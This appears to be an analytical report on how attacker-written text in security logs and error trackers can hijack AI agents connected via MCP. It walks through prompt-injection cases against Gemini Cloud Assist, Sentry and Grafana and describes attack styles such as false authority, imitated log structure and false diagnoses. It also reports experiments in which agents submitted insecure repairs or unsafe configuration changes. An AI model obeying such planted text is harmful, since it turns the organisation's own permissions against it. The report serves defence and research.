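# Whether trusted security tools become a confused-deputy channel for AI agents

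## The confused deputy, and agents that read security data

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The person making the request doesn't need to steal a password or break into anything, because the program's permissions already allow the action. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, introduced the term in 1988.

The term has come back into use with AI agents, which are language models that perform tasks by calling tools, such as a log search or a command line. Many organisations now connect agents to their security platforms, which collect and report on activity in their computer systems. The logs, alerts and error reports in these platforms are called telemetry, and outsiders, including attackers, write some of their content. An agent that mistakes an attacker's text for an instruction may carry it out with the organisation's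 permissions.

### Hardy's compiler

The original case, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* as a "nearly true story", happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX, which also held Tymshare's billing records in a file called BILL.

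A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing records with debugging output.

Every permission check had passed, so it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output in it. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler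 whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had given it a licence for the statistics, and it was supposed to rely on the permissions of the user who ran it for the debugging output. But it could not specify which authority applied to a given request, so the operating system allowed any request that either one permitted.

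Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority, so a request for the billing file would fail. This solved the problem for the compiler, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and programs also needed permission for things other than files.

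### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program requests, without the program specifying on whose behalf it acts. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises but does not select. The paper compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone judged worthy. Ordinary Unix file access works this way. A program supplies a file name but no credentials, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds.

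Hardy's alternative was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler one capability, for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it just by knowing its name, so the compiler would not need to examine file names.

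A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues pointed out that if a program holds several capabilities and tries each one until something works, it is back in the compiler's position. To avoid this, it has to keep track of what each capability is for. A compiler can do that with a few lines of fixed code. It is much less clear whether a language model can do it reliably, since it works out what to do next from text.

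### A working day in a security team

An imaginary online shop has a small security operations centre, the team that watches for, investigates and responds to attacks. At eight in the morning, an analyst reviews what happened overnight.

The shop's web application firewall has blocked several thousand requests. It stands between the internet and the website, compares each incoming request with a set of rules, and stops those that resemble known attacks. A typical record of a blocked request lists the time, the sender's network address, the web address requested, the browser name sent with the request and the rule it broke. Cloudflare's firewall logs a bad request word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

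These records go to an alert manager, which the industry calls a SIEM (security information and event management). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance for security staff, describes a SIEM as a product that gathers logs from firewalls, intrusion detectors, individual machines and applications, and compares them with a baseline of normal activity. It also translates between their formats, since one source may label the sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". When something departs from the baseline or matches a rule, the SIEM raises an alert.

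One alert this morning is about a staff account that logged in from two countries within an hour. The analyst has to decide whether this is a break-in or a member of staff using a VPN on holiday. Most of the job is making such decisions. According to the guidance, when false alarms pile up, teams develop "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or respond late, so they might understandably want a machine to read the queue.

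To settle the matter, the analyst checks the endpoint protection software on the employee's laptop. For each program that started, it records the program that launched it, the user, the time and the command line (the exact text of the command). In one example, Microsoft had an agent search 90 days of such records for pairs of programs that had run together fewer than five times, and return a ranked table with a risk assessment. Without the agent, an analyst would have had to write a fairly complex database query.

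In the afternoon the checkout fails for some customers, and a developer opens the error tracker. An error tracker stores an event for each crash, including a stack trace, which is the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed. Redpanda's *Sentry Managed MCP Server* (2026), which documents a connection to the error tracker Sentry, also lists the affected software releases, descriptive tags and the code changes most likely to be responsible. Developers use error trackers more than security staff do, but these tools belong here because they too collect reports from machines the shop does not control, in this case its customers' browsers.

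Finally the team responds. It might block an address, cut the laptop off from the network or revoke the employee's credentials. Larger organisations automate some of this with a second kind of product, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs "playbooks" of steps that staff have written in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured SOAR may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and disrupt the service. But a sentence in a log cannot add a new step to a playbook, whereas an agent decides on its steps as it reads.

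### Agents that report and agents that act

Agents usually reach these platforms through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside tools and returning the tools' output. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application itself. It runs a separate client for each connection, and every client talks to one server, which offers tools such as "search the logs". (The protocol's documents use "capability" for a feature that a client or server supports, which has nothing to do with Hardy's tokens.)

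By design, no MCP server can read the whole conversation or see into another server, but the host gathers the results from all of them for the model. The model's input can therefore contain a line from the firewall log next to the user's request, while the model has access to tools from other servers. Semgrep, a security company that proposes capabilities as the remedy, connects this arrangement to Hardy's case in its essay *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). An agent linked to a mail server and a command line has the authority of both, and MCP has no rule that limits a request arising from an email to the email tools.

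The protocol is already heavily used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits when it announced its July release. Downloads are a poor measure of working agents because automated builds repeatedly fetch the same software. In the same announcement, the monitoring company Honeycomb reported that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its platform each month, which is a more telling figure.

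The most important distinction here is between agents that report and agents that act. A reporting agent reads telemetry and gives a person an answer. Microsoft's MCP server for Sentinel, its SIEM, mainly supports this kind of work. Through it an agent can fetch incidents and evidence, hunt for signs of an intrusion, or give a verdict on a suspicious account or web address. Microsoft expects analysts to check the output before they act on it. A sentence planted in the telemetry could still distort the answer, and a hurried analyst could still believe it, but a person decides whether to act.

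An acting agent can make changes itself. Cloudflare offers an MCP server through which an agent can read an account's settings, suggest changes and make them. It covers more than 2,500 operations, including those that control a company's domain names and security products. The user chooses the agent's permissions when connecting it, and a careful user can limit them tightly. But the user sets them once, before the agent has read any log entries, and they then apply to whatever the agent requests. They work like the licence to write in the home directory that Hardy describes.

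Error trackers lead to action in a slightly different way. Sentry suggests that users ask a connected agent to diagnose an issue and propose solutions. The integrations in Sentry's *Coding Agents* can also send Sentry's own analysis of a bug straight to a coding agent, which writes a fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change for the developers to review. This agent needs tools for editing code, and often for running it.

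For this reason, a read-only connection does not limit an agent to reporting. The server that Redpanda describes can only read from Sentry, but if the agent using it also has a command line on a developer's laptop, it can act on what it reads. In a March post on tool annotations, which servers can use to label a tool read-only or destructive, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that risk is a property of the whole session and the mix of tools in it. They also stressed that the annotations are only hints, because an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Few people seem to choose read-only access when they have the option. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

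### One stream of text

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing its task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter will give the CV to the model.

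David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because security staff kept comparing this attack with an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written website pastes it into a query, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website fixes the command first and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value. The database never treats that value as part of the command, whatever it contains.

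A language model has no such second slot. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one from all those before it. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a log entry all arrive in that one sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. This is almost unavoidable, because a model cannot summarise a log entry without letting it influence the output.

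Developers mark which parts of the input are instructions and which are data, and they train models to give priority to the real instructions. This helps, but the distinction is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it. When CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, which testers developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the increase suggests caution about any low attack success rate measured only with familiar attacks.

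David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's engineers could in principle separate the compiler's two authorities, because they knew which input was a file name and which line of code used it. But any passage a model reads might act as a request. Security writers disagree about whether "confused deputy" is the right name for the resulting attacks, but such attacks have already worked on agents connected to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare. One was shown at the DEF CON security conference and covered in SecurityWeek's *"Ghostjacking" Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

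Security teams have good reasons to trust their platforms. Intruders often try to alter or delete logs to hide their tracks, and a central store protects records from this once they exist. But if a stranger puts a sentence into a web request, an accurate firewall log will contain that sentence, and an agent will receive it from the trusted platform over a connection its owner approved. Does trust in the platform carry over to text that the platform only recorded?

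## How an attacker's words enter trusted records

Trusting a security platform is not a reason to trust the text in its records, because none of the usual checks cover who wrote that text. Suppose a stranger sends the imaginary shop's website a request that resembles a known attack, and puts a sentence addressed to an AI agent in the field meant for the browser's name.

### The path of one sentence

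The browser name travels in the User-Agent header, a line that a program sends with a web request to describe itself. Browsers fill it in automatically, but a sender can put any text there without having an account, and the website cannot verify it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of language models that read security logs, assumes this kind of attacker. The attacker has no credentials, cannot reach the internal network and cannot change a log once the platform has stored it. They can only send traffic to public services, knowing that a model will later read the records.

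The shop's firewall checks the request against its rules and blocks it, so the attack on the website fails. The firewall then logs the request, including a copy of the browser name. Its rules look for text that could harm a web server, which an ordinary English sentence usually can't. Even if a rule did catch the sentence, the firewall would still log it.

The shop's firewall sends the record to the shop's SIEM over an authenticated connection. The SIEM confirms the sender, then translates and stores the record. The SIEM's protection against tampering then covers the whole record, including the stranger's sentence.

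In the morning, the analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent connects to the SIEM's MCP server, which confirms that the analyst may read these records. The server then returns them, which puts the attacker's sentence in the model's input.

Every check worked, but an authenticated connection only proves which platform sent a record, not who wrote the words in it. A clerk's stamp on a court transcript similarly confirms that a witness spoke the words, but nobody would take them for the court's own instructions. An analyst who knows what a browser name is will read a firewall record the same way, probably without thinking about it.

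### Fields that defenders have to copy

The browser name is an attacker-writable field, a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. There are many others, and defenders copy them unchanged because their contents are evidence. A login system records the username in a failed attempt even if no such user exists, since a run of strange names may reveal someone guessing passwords. A company's public name servers, which translate domain names into network addresses, answer queries from anyone, and a query can contain invented words. The sender of an email writes its subject line and many of its other headers. Pandey and Bhujang also count web addresses and the data submitted with a request as attacker-writable.

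In most indirect prompt injection, the attacker has to get a user to open a poisoned document or web page, but with security tools the defender routinely collects the attacker's text. Pandey and Bhujang note that one request can contain both an attempted break-in and an instruction for the model to ignore it.

Blocking a request doesn't keep its text out of the logs, and an attacker may want the block because analysts ask agents to review blocked requests. Researchers at the security company Tenet planted text in Cloudflare's logs by deliberately sending requests that its firewall would reject, according to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

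Firewalls also record suspicious requests in detail. In 2019, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a field to its firewall logs that gives more context about why a rule matched (AWS, 2019). AWS said the field would help customers investigate false alarms and see which parts of requests attackers often targeted. One of its published sample records includes a header that the sender made up, followed by a fragment of SQL. The record repeats the pieces of the fragment that triggered the rule.

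In Cloudflare's *Firewall Events*, the browser name, path and query that the visitor supplies appear in the same list of fields as the time, rule and firewall action that the platform writes. A record can also include a score for how likely the request is to contain a prompt injection. An agent could use the score as a warning, but the request's text would still be there for it to read.

### Events sent with a public key

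Error trackers and monitoring platforms also accept whole events from outside through a public ingest key. Website owners place this write-only key in public web pages so that visitors' browsers can report problems. Sentry's version is the DSN (data source name), an address that contains a public key, a server and a project number. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses client tokens.

These keys are public because the reports come from machines the website owner doesn't control. If the shop's checkout crashes in a customer's browser, that browser has to send the report, so the page's code must contain the key. Anyone can read that code, so a secret key would not stay secret there. For this reason, Datadog tells developers in *API and Application Keys* to use client tokens in browser, mobile and television apps instead of its more sensitive API keys. Sentry's DSNs once had a secret part as well,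 but Sentry has effectively retired it.

The companies argue that publishing the keys is safe because the keys do not give access to stored data. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that a public key is not a vulnerability, because a stranger who has it can send error events but cannot read, change or delete anything. Datadog's *Real User Monitoring Data Security* similarly states that a client token poses "no risk of data loss", though it recommends precautions against other misuse.

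This is a good argument about confidentiality. It was also a reasonable one about security in general while only people read the events, because a false report could do little more than waste a developer's time. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* acknowledges that anyone could send an organisation events "with any information they want", and describes such abuse as rare. But permission to write an event becomes much more valuable to an attacker if an agent with command-line access reads it.

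The available precautions help only a little. Sentry lets customers block network addresses and replace a key, but the new key has to go into the public page too. Replacing a key in a mobile app is harder, because copies of the old version remain on people's phones. Datadog describes a stronger arrangement, in which the page contains a placeholder and the site owner's server adds the real token after checking that the visitor has signed in. This would keep out anonymous strangers but not an attacker who opened a customer account, and it would lose reports from honest visitors who hadn't signed in.

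An attacker has more freedom with a public key than with a copied field. A firewall's record of a blocked request describes a request that someone actually sent, but the sender of an error event can invent almost all of it, including the crash it reports.

The table compares some common records. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) adds intrusion alerts, fraud alerts and vendor bulletins to the places where planted text might appear.

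| Record | What an outsider can choose | What the platform typically adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web request | Browser name, path, query, referring page and other headers | Time, rule, action taken, sender's network address |
| Failed login | Attempted username | Time, result, network address |
| Domain name query | The name requested | Time, network address |
| Reported phishing email | Sender's display name, subject, body, many headers | Time of arrival, results of spam checks |
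| Sentry error event | Error message, stack trace, tags, account of what happened before the crash | Time of arrival |
| Datadog browser event | Log message, page address, names of user actions | Time of arrival, location estimated from the network address |
| Support ticket | The whole message | Ticket number, time of arrival |

An outsider also has some influence over the right-hand column, for example by choosing which machine to send from, but a network address can't contain a sentence.

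### Where authorship disappears

The firewall's own record still gives a fair idea of who wrote what. Someone who knows Cloudflare's format will see that a visitor supplied the value of "ClientRequestUserAgent" and the platform supplied "RuleID". However, the record only implies this through its field names, which other software may merge or discard.

This often begins with parsing. Devo, a SIEM vendor, documents how it turns nested AWS firewall records into flat columns. In its example, the values of several request headers are joined into one string with commas between them, so a value that contained a comma could look like two values. A SIEM's translation between formats, called normalisation, can cause a similar problem if a general field such as "message" holds a vendor's explanation in one record and a visitor's text in the next.

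The software that prepares records for a model may flatten them again. In the simplest of Pandey and Bhujang's set-ups, it writes each field as a name, an equals sign and a value, then joins the fields into one passage. The passage keeps the field names, but a value can contain text that looks like another field or the end of the log.

Formatting can make the attacker's text look official. Many tools use Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks produce headings and blocks of code. Tenet's researchers used Markdown to add a recommended "resolution" to a false Sentry error. A developer would expect genuine advice from Sentry to have a heading and a code block too.

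The agent then receives the record as the output of an MCP tool. The host can identify which server returned it and so attribute the whole result to Sentry, even though a stranger submitted the error message it contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet as saying that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot check whether an event came from a real crash.

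Developers, like agents, cannot tell from an event alone where it came from. In *Getting server errors from a server I don't own*, a thread on Sentry's forum, a user asks about error reports that mention an unfamiliar web address. The user wonders whether someone has the project's key, whether a sender could fake the address, or whether old domain records have misdirected some traffic. The reply confirms that people can always submit false data with a DSN. A developer can investigate further by checking the code or the server's own logs, and an agent with the right tools could do some of that too.

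A second AI system can remove the last sign that an attacker wrote the text. In Tenet's demonstration, Sentry's error-analysis agent, Seer, read a planted error and included the attacker's "resolution" in its analysis as its own finding, according to SC Media. A coding agent then received the analysis from Sentry and acted on it. Attributing the resolution to Sentry was correct in a narrow sense, because Sentry's software had written the analysis.

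### Why defenders can't just delete the text

Removing suspicious sentences before storing a record could destroy evidence of an attack. If a browser name contains instructions for an AI agent, an investigator would want to know the exact wording, when it arrived and which other systems received it. A filter would also make mistakes. For example, it might remove a prompt injection that a customer quoted in a support ticket to report it.

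Existing tools for removing text from logs are fairly blunt. AWS lets customers redact the path, the query string, a single header or the HTTP method (the type of request) in records for rules that examine those fields. The log then shows "REDACTED" whether or not the original text was harmless. Customers can also filter out whole entries, but AWS warns that they will not have those entries for later investigations, which are a main reason security teams keep logs.

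### Older attacks through logs

Attackers put harmful text in logs long before anyone connected language models to those logs. In log forging, an attacker includes a line break in text that a program will record. If a login system writes one line per attempt, a username containing a line break can end the real entry and start a false one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a crafted username that makes failed logins appear successful, which could frame an innocent user.

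The flaw entered the standard catalogue of software weaknesses in July 2006, according to CVEFeed's *CWE-117* (2006). Security products have had it too. GCVE's *CWE-117* lists a 2023 vulnerability in a SOAR product from Splunk. An outsider could send the product a web request containing terminal control codes, characters that control how a command-line window displays text. The codes went into a log file and took effect when someone on staff viewed the file in a terminal.

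Programmers can prevent log forging without losing evidence by encoding each line break as visible characters, so that it no longer starts a new line. This works because only a few characters have a special meaning in a log file or terminal. But a language model may respond to any sentence, so there is no comparable list of characters to encode.

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, did far more damage. Log4j, a logging library used in a great many Java programs, replaced certain expressions in messages with values from elsewhere. If an expression named a server, vulnerable versions contacted that server and could run code it supplied, so an attacker could take over a machine by getting it to log a short piece of text. Attackers put such expressions in browser names, usernames and anything else a program was likely to record.

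The sample firewall record in Devo's documentation contains a Log4Shell attempt. AWS's firewall labelled the attempt correctly, but the attacker's expression was still in the log. If a vulnerable program downstream had logged that text again, it could have run the attacker's code.

Log4Shell is the closest precedent for attacks on agents that read telemetry. In both cases, a harmless-looking record leads to an action when a program later interprets it, and the attacker doesn't need to break into the logging platform. Log4Shell was easier to fix, because Log4j's maintainers could remove lookups from logged messages, a feature that a logging library doesn't need, whereas an agent can't review logs without interpreting their text.

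### Gemini Cloud Assist

In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google that a log entry could plant a phishing link in a summary written by Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant that explains logs and answers questions for Google Cloud customers. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, published in September 2025, describes how its researchers sent a web request to a small program in a mock victim's account, with instructions in the browser name. Google's logging service stored the request. When the mock victim asked Gemini about the log entry, Gemini included the researchers' message and link in its summary.

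The researchers combined prompt injection with a technique much like log forging. Their text imitated the end of the browser-name field so that Gemini would treat what followed as separate from the log entry. The victim was unlikely to notice, because the interface hid the full text unless they opened "Additional prompt details".

A general question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could lead Gemini to the poisoned entry even if the victim hadn't selected it. Tenable listed ten Google Cloud services that could receive such text from the public and noted that an attacker could send it to many customers at once.

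Tenable also proposed a more serious attack, in which Gemini would look up a customer's cloud resources or badly configured permissions and put the details in a link. Tenable thought this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query that information, but did not report doing so. In the phishing demonstration, Gemini acted as a reporting agent, and the victim still had to follow the link and enter a password.

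Google confirmed the problem in January 2025, paid Tenable a bounty and reported a fix in March. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the risk as medium and says the fix was to stop showing clickable links in log summaries. This makes the phishing attack less convincing, but it doesn't stop a visitor's words from reaching Gemini.

### GrafanaGhost

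The evidence for GrafanaGhost is less clear, because the company that found the flaw and the company that fixed it disagree about what an attacker could do. Grafana displays financial figures, customer records and telemetry on dashboards, and includes an AI assistant. In April 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, announced that outsiders could use the assistant to steal this data.

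According to CyberScoop's *'GrafanaGhost' bypasses Grafana's AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attack began with a crafted web address and instructions hidden in material that the assistant would process. The instructions told the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server. Grafana's request for the image would send the victim's data to that server as part of the image's address. Grafana normally blocks external images, but Noma's researchers found a kind of address that its check wrongly accepted as internal. The model also refused the instructions until the researchers found a keyword that made it treat them as legitimate.

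Noma said the theft needed "zero user interaction". Grafana Labs rejected this in a statement that Hackread published in full in *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*. Its security chief, Joe McManus, said a user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. The company patched the image check and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug.

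Each company has a commercial interest in its version. Noma's is hard to accept as it stands, because even in the description of its research in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry. SecurityWeek also quoted Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who thought the danger would depend on whether a customer had turned on the AI features and restricted outgoing connections.

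Neither company disputes that an outsider's instructions could reach the assistant through material Grafana had collected, but they disagree about how readily the assistant would obey them. If Grafana Labs is right, the assistant recognised the planted text and warned the user about it, so in this case the model was a better defence than the image check.

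## How often models are misled by poisoned records

Noma and Grafana Labs disagreed about how readily an assistant would follow instructions planted in telemetry. Researchers can measure this by putting known text into records and counting how often a model is misled. In published experiments, the rate ranges from zero to almost 98%, depending on the model, its task and, above all, the kind of text planted.

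### Hiding an attack from the analyst

Pandey and Bhujang tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as an analyst's assistant. They generated artificial logs modelled on two public collections of network attacks. Each test used 80 harmless records and 120 that showed an attack, such as an SQL injection or repeated password guesses. In each attack record, they added text meant for the model to one field that an attacker could write to.

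The tests used four kinds of text. Plain commands told the model to disregard its instructions. False authority was a claim that someone in the security team had already cleared the record. Imitated structure was a false end to the log followed by a verdict, much as Tenable's researchers did with Gemini. Fake encoding was a command made to look like encoded data.

The model had to either label a record as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination under four set-ups, for a total of 48 tests. The first set-up had no defence. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the values were untrusted data. The third was stronger, adding a filter that replaced suspicious wording before the model saw it. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed form for the answer, such as one of three labels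 or one of three prewritten recommendations.

Plain commands never got a malicious record labelled benign, even with no defence. They sometimes worked in the other tasks, but at most 15% of the time. Fake encoding never worked. The table shows how often the other two kinds of text succeeded.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
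| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier published findings. It predicted that plain commands would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended labelling test, but the actual rate was zero, probably because developers now train models to resist such familiar phrases.

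The defences helped, but adding more of them did not always improve results. Tags cut the success rate of false authority in labelling from 68% to 15%, but also restricting the model to fixed answers raised it to 33%. With 120 malicious records per test, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so this rise is unlikely to be chance. The researchers say it happens because the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. A model that has misjudged the record can still choose the wrong label from a short list.

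Averaged over all the texts and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. This average understates the risk from a competent attacker, who would not use the half of the texts that hardly ever worked. For the texts using false authority and imitated structure alone, the rate fell from about 50% to just under 24%.

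### Why summaries fare worst

A model that labels a record picks from a few answers, but to summarise the record it must decide what matters, what to leave out and how confident to sound. Planted text can influence any of these decisions. In one case, the model described a record containing an obvious SQL injection as routine application traffic.

In the undefended test with imitated structure, the planted text corrupted 96% of summaries without producing an explicit "benign" label. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

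The scoring explains part of the gap between tasks. In the labelling tests, poisoning succeeded only if the model chose "benign"; a downgrade from "malicious" to "suspicious" did not count. In the summary tests, it succeeded if the model omitted or softened the attack. The 96% and 17% figures for imitated structure therefore don't measure quite the same thing, though both give an analyst good reason to worry.

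None of this required the model to have any tools. Suppose the analyst at the imaginary shop asks for a summary of the night's blocked requests. She will investigate what the summary mentions and has no particular reason to open a record it leaves out. If the intruder behind an omitted record also sent a request that got past the firewall, they have more time before anyone looks. The summary might also go to another agent that can act, as Seer's analysis did in Tenet's demonstration.

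The exact percentages apply only to one small model from 2024, which judged tidy, artificial records one at a time. Real platforms cut off long values and rearrange fields, which might make planted text ineffective or more convincing. The attacker in these tests also couldn't revise the text after seeing how the model responded.

### False diagnoses

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied IT operations agents, which have much more power. When an alert goes off, these agents search logs, performance measurements and traces for the cause, then submit a repair. The agents in the experiments could also run commands.

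The researchers set up three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They attacked each one only through its public interface, using a tool that sent malformed requests containing planted text. On the social network, 120 requests produced 29 poisoned records. The requests also caused enough errors to trigger an alert, which started the agent, so the attacker didn't have to wait for someone to ask about the logs.

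The planted text gave a false explanation for the errors and suggested a matching repair that would have made the system less secure. Depending on the trial, the repair would have added a software source controlled by the attacker, returned a program to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weakened a security setting. The text did not order the agent to abandon its task.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials across the three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent submitted the attacker's repair in 90% of the trials: 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Even the more careful agent design with GPT-4.1 submitted the attacker's repair 82% of the time.

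Ordinary prompt injections were far less effective. The researchers collected ten from public sources and tried them on the social network with GPT-4o, one of the easiest combinations to attack, and none succeeded. In 54% of these runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. False diagnoses also consistently got past three prompt-injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

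As in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, text that openly gave orders failed, while text that looked like relevant information succeeded. This casts doubt on training models to ignore instructions in data as a solution, because an agent investigating a fault has to believe some of what it reads, and an error message that explains a failure is normally useful.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. An outsider might not have known this detail, and a human reviewer could reasonably take it as a sign that the agent had investigated properly.

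The attack's success rate also depended on the kind of telemetry. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the social network but 82% on the hotel service, where an outsider could influence only the web addresses in traces. The software encoded punctuation and spaces in those addresses, which often garbled the planted text. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on the shop, which collected more records that outsiders couldn't affect, so its agent was less likely to read a poisoned one.

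A few features of the experiment probably favoured the attacker. The applications had no real fault, whereas in a real outage the agent might find better evidence for another cause. The researchers also counted the repairs that agents submitted, whether or not anyone carried them out. They used another model to judge whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The main trials included no special defence, and the researchers' telemetry sanitiser later stopped the same attacks.

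### False approvals

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) tested whether planted text could make an agent choose an unsafe tool. In each of its 130 network-operations scenarios, an agent receives a legitimate task, such as investigating lost network traffic, along with a ticket, alert, log extract or chat message. The agent then chooses one of six simulated tools. Most are fairly safe, but one changes the network's configuration, which requires approval in a separate record.

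Attack text appears in 80 scenarios. Half use a blunt instruction to skip the approval process or make the change at once, and half use a claim that approval already exists, for example from a manager, a vendor or the security team. Another 40 scenarios contain no attack, and the last ten contain a properly approved change, so a defence cannot score well by blocking everything.

The tests used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 attack trials. The rate was 97.5% for the more plausible claims and 67.5% for the blunt demands. Blunt demands had failed completely on the social network with GPT-4o, so not all language models resist crude attacks. A security team might prefer a small model because it can run on the team's own machines and keep the logs private, but the team would need to test that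 model separately.

A warning in the prompt that the attached text was untrusted reduced the overall rate to 25.6%. Repeating the warning after the text brought it to 21.7%, and putting clear markers around the text brought it to 18.3%. The results varied widely between models. With the simple warning, Llama's rate fell from 58.8% to 3.8%, while Qwen still chose an unsafe action 63.8% of the time.

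Shayoni and colleagues also had the same model review each proposed action in a second call that left out the planted text. This reduced the rate to 10%. Blocking every configuration change reduced it to 5%, but also stopped all the approved changes. The remaining unsafe actions were presumably requests for the network's internal layout, which the block didn't cover.

The best result came from ordinary software that checked the separate approval record before allowing a change. It let through every approved change and no unsafe action in the 240 attack trials. This was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark assumes that an attacker can write a false approval in a ticket but cannot alter the real record. The result supports using such a check where that assumption holds, but it does not show whether the models had become any better at recognising false claims.

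### A public competition

Much larger tests of newer models have been done outside security operations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

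Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's family seemed to matter more than its capability.

These lower rates are not directly comparable with the 90% in the operations experiments because the denominators differ. Pasquini and colleagues measured a finished method of attack, while the competition counted every attempt, including early experiments and bad ideas, and usually required concealment as well. When its organisers reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate was 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL.

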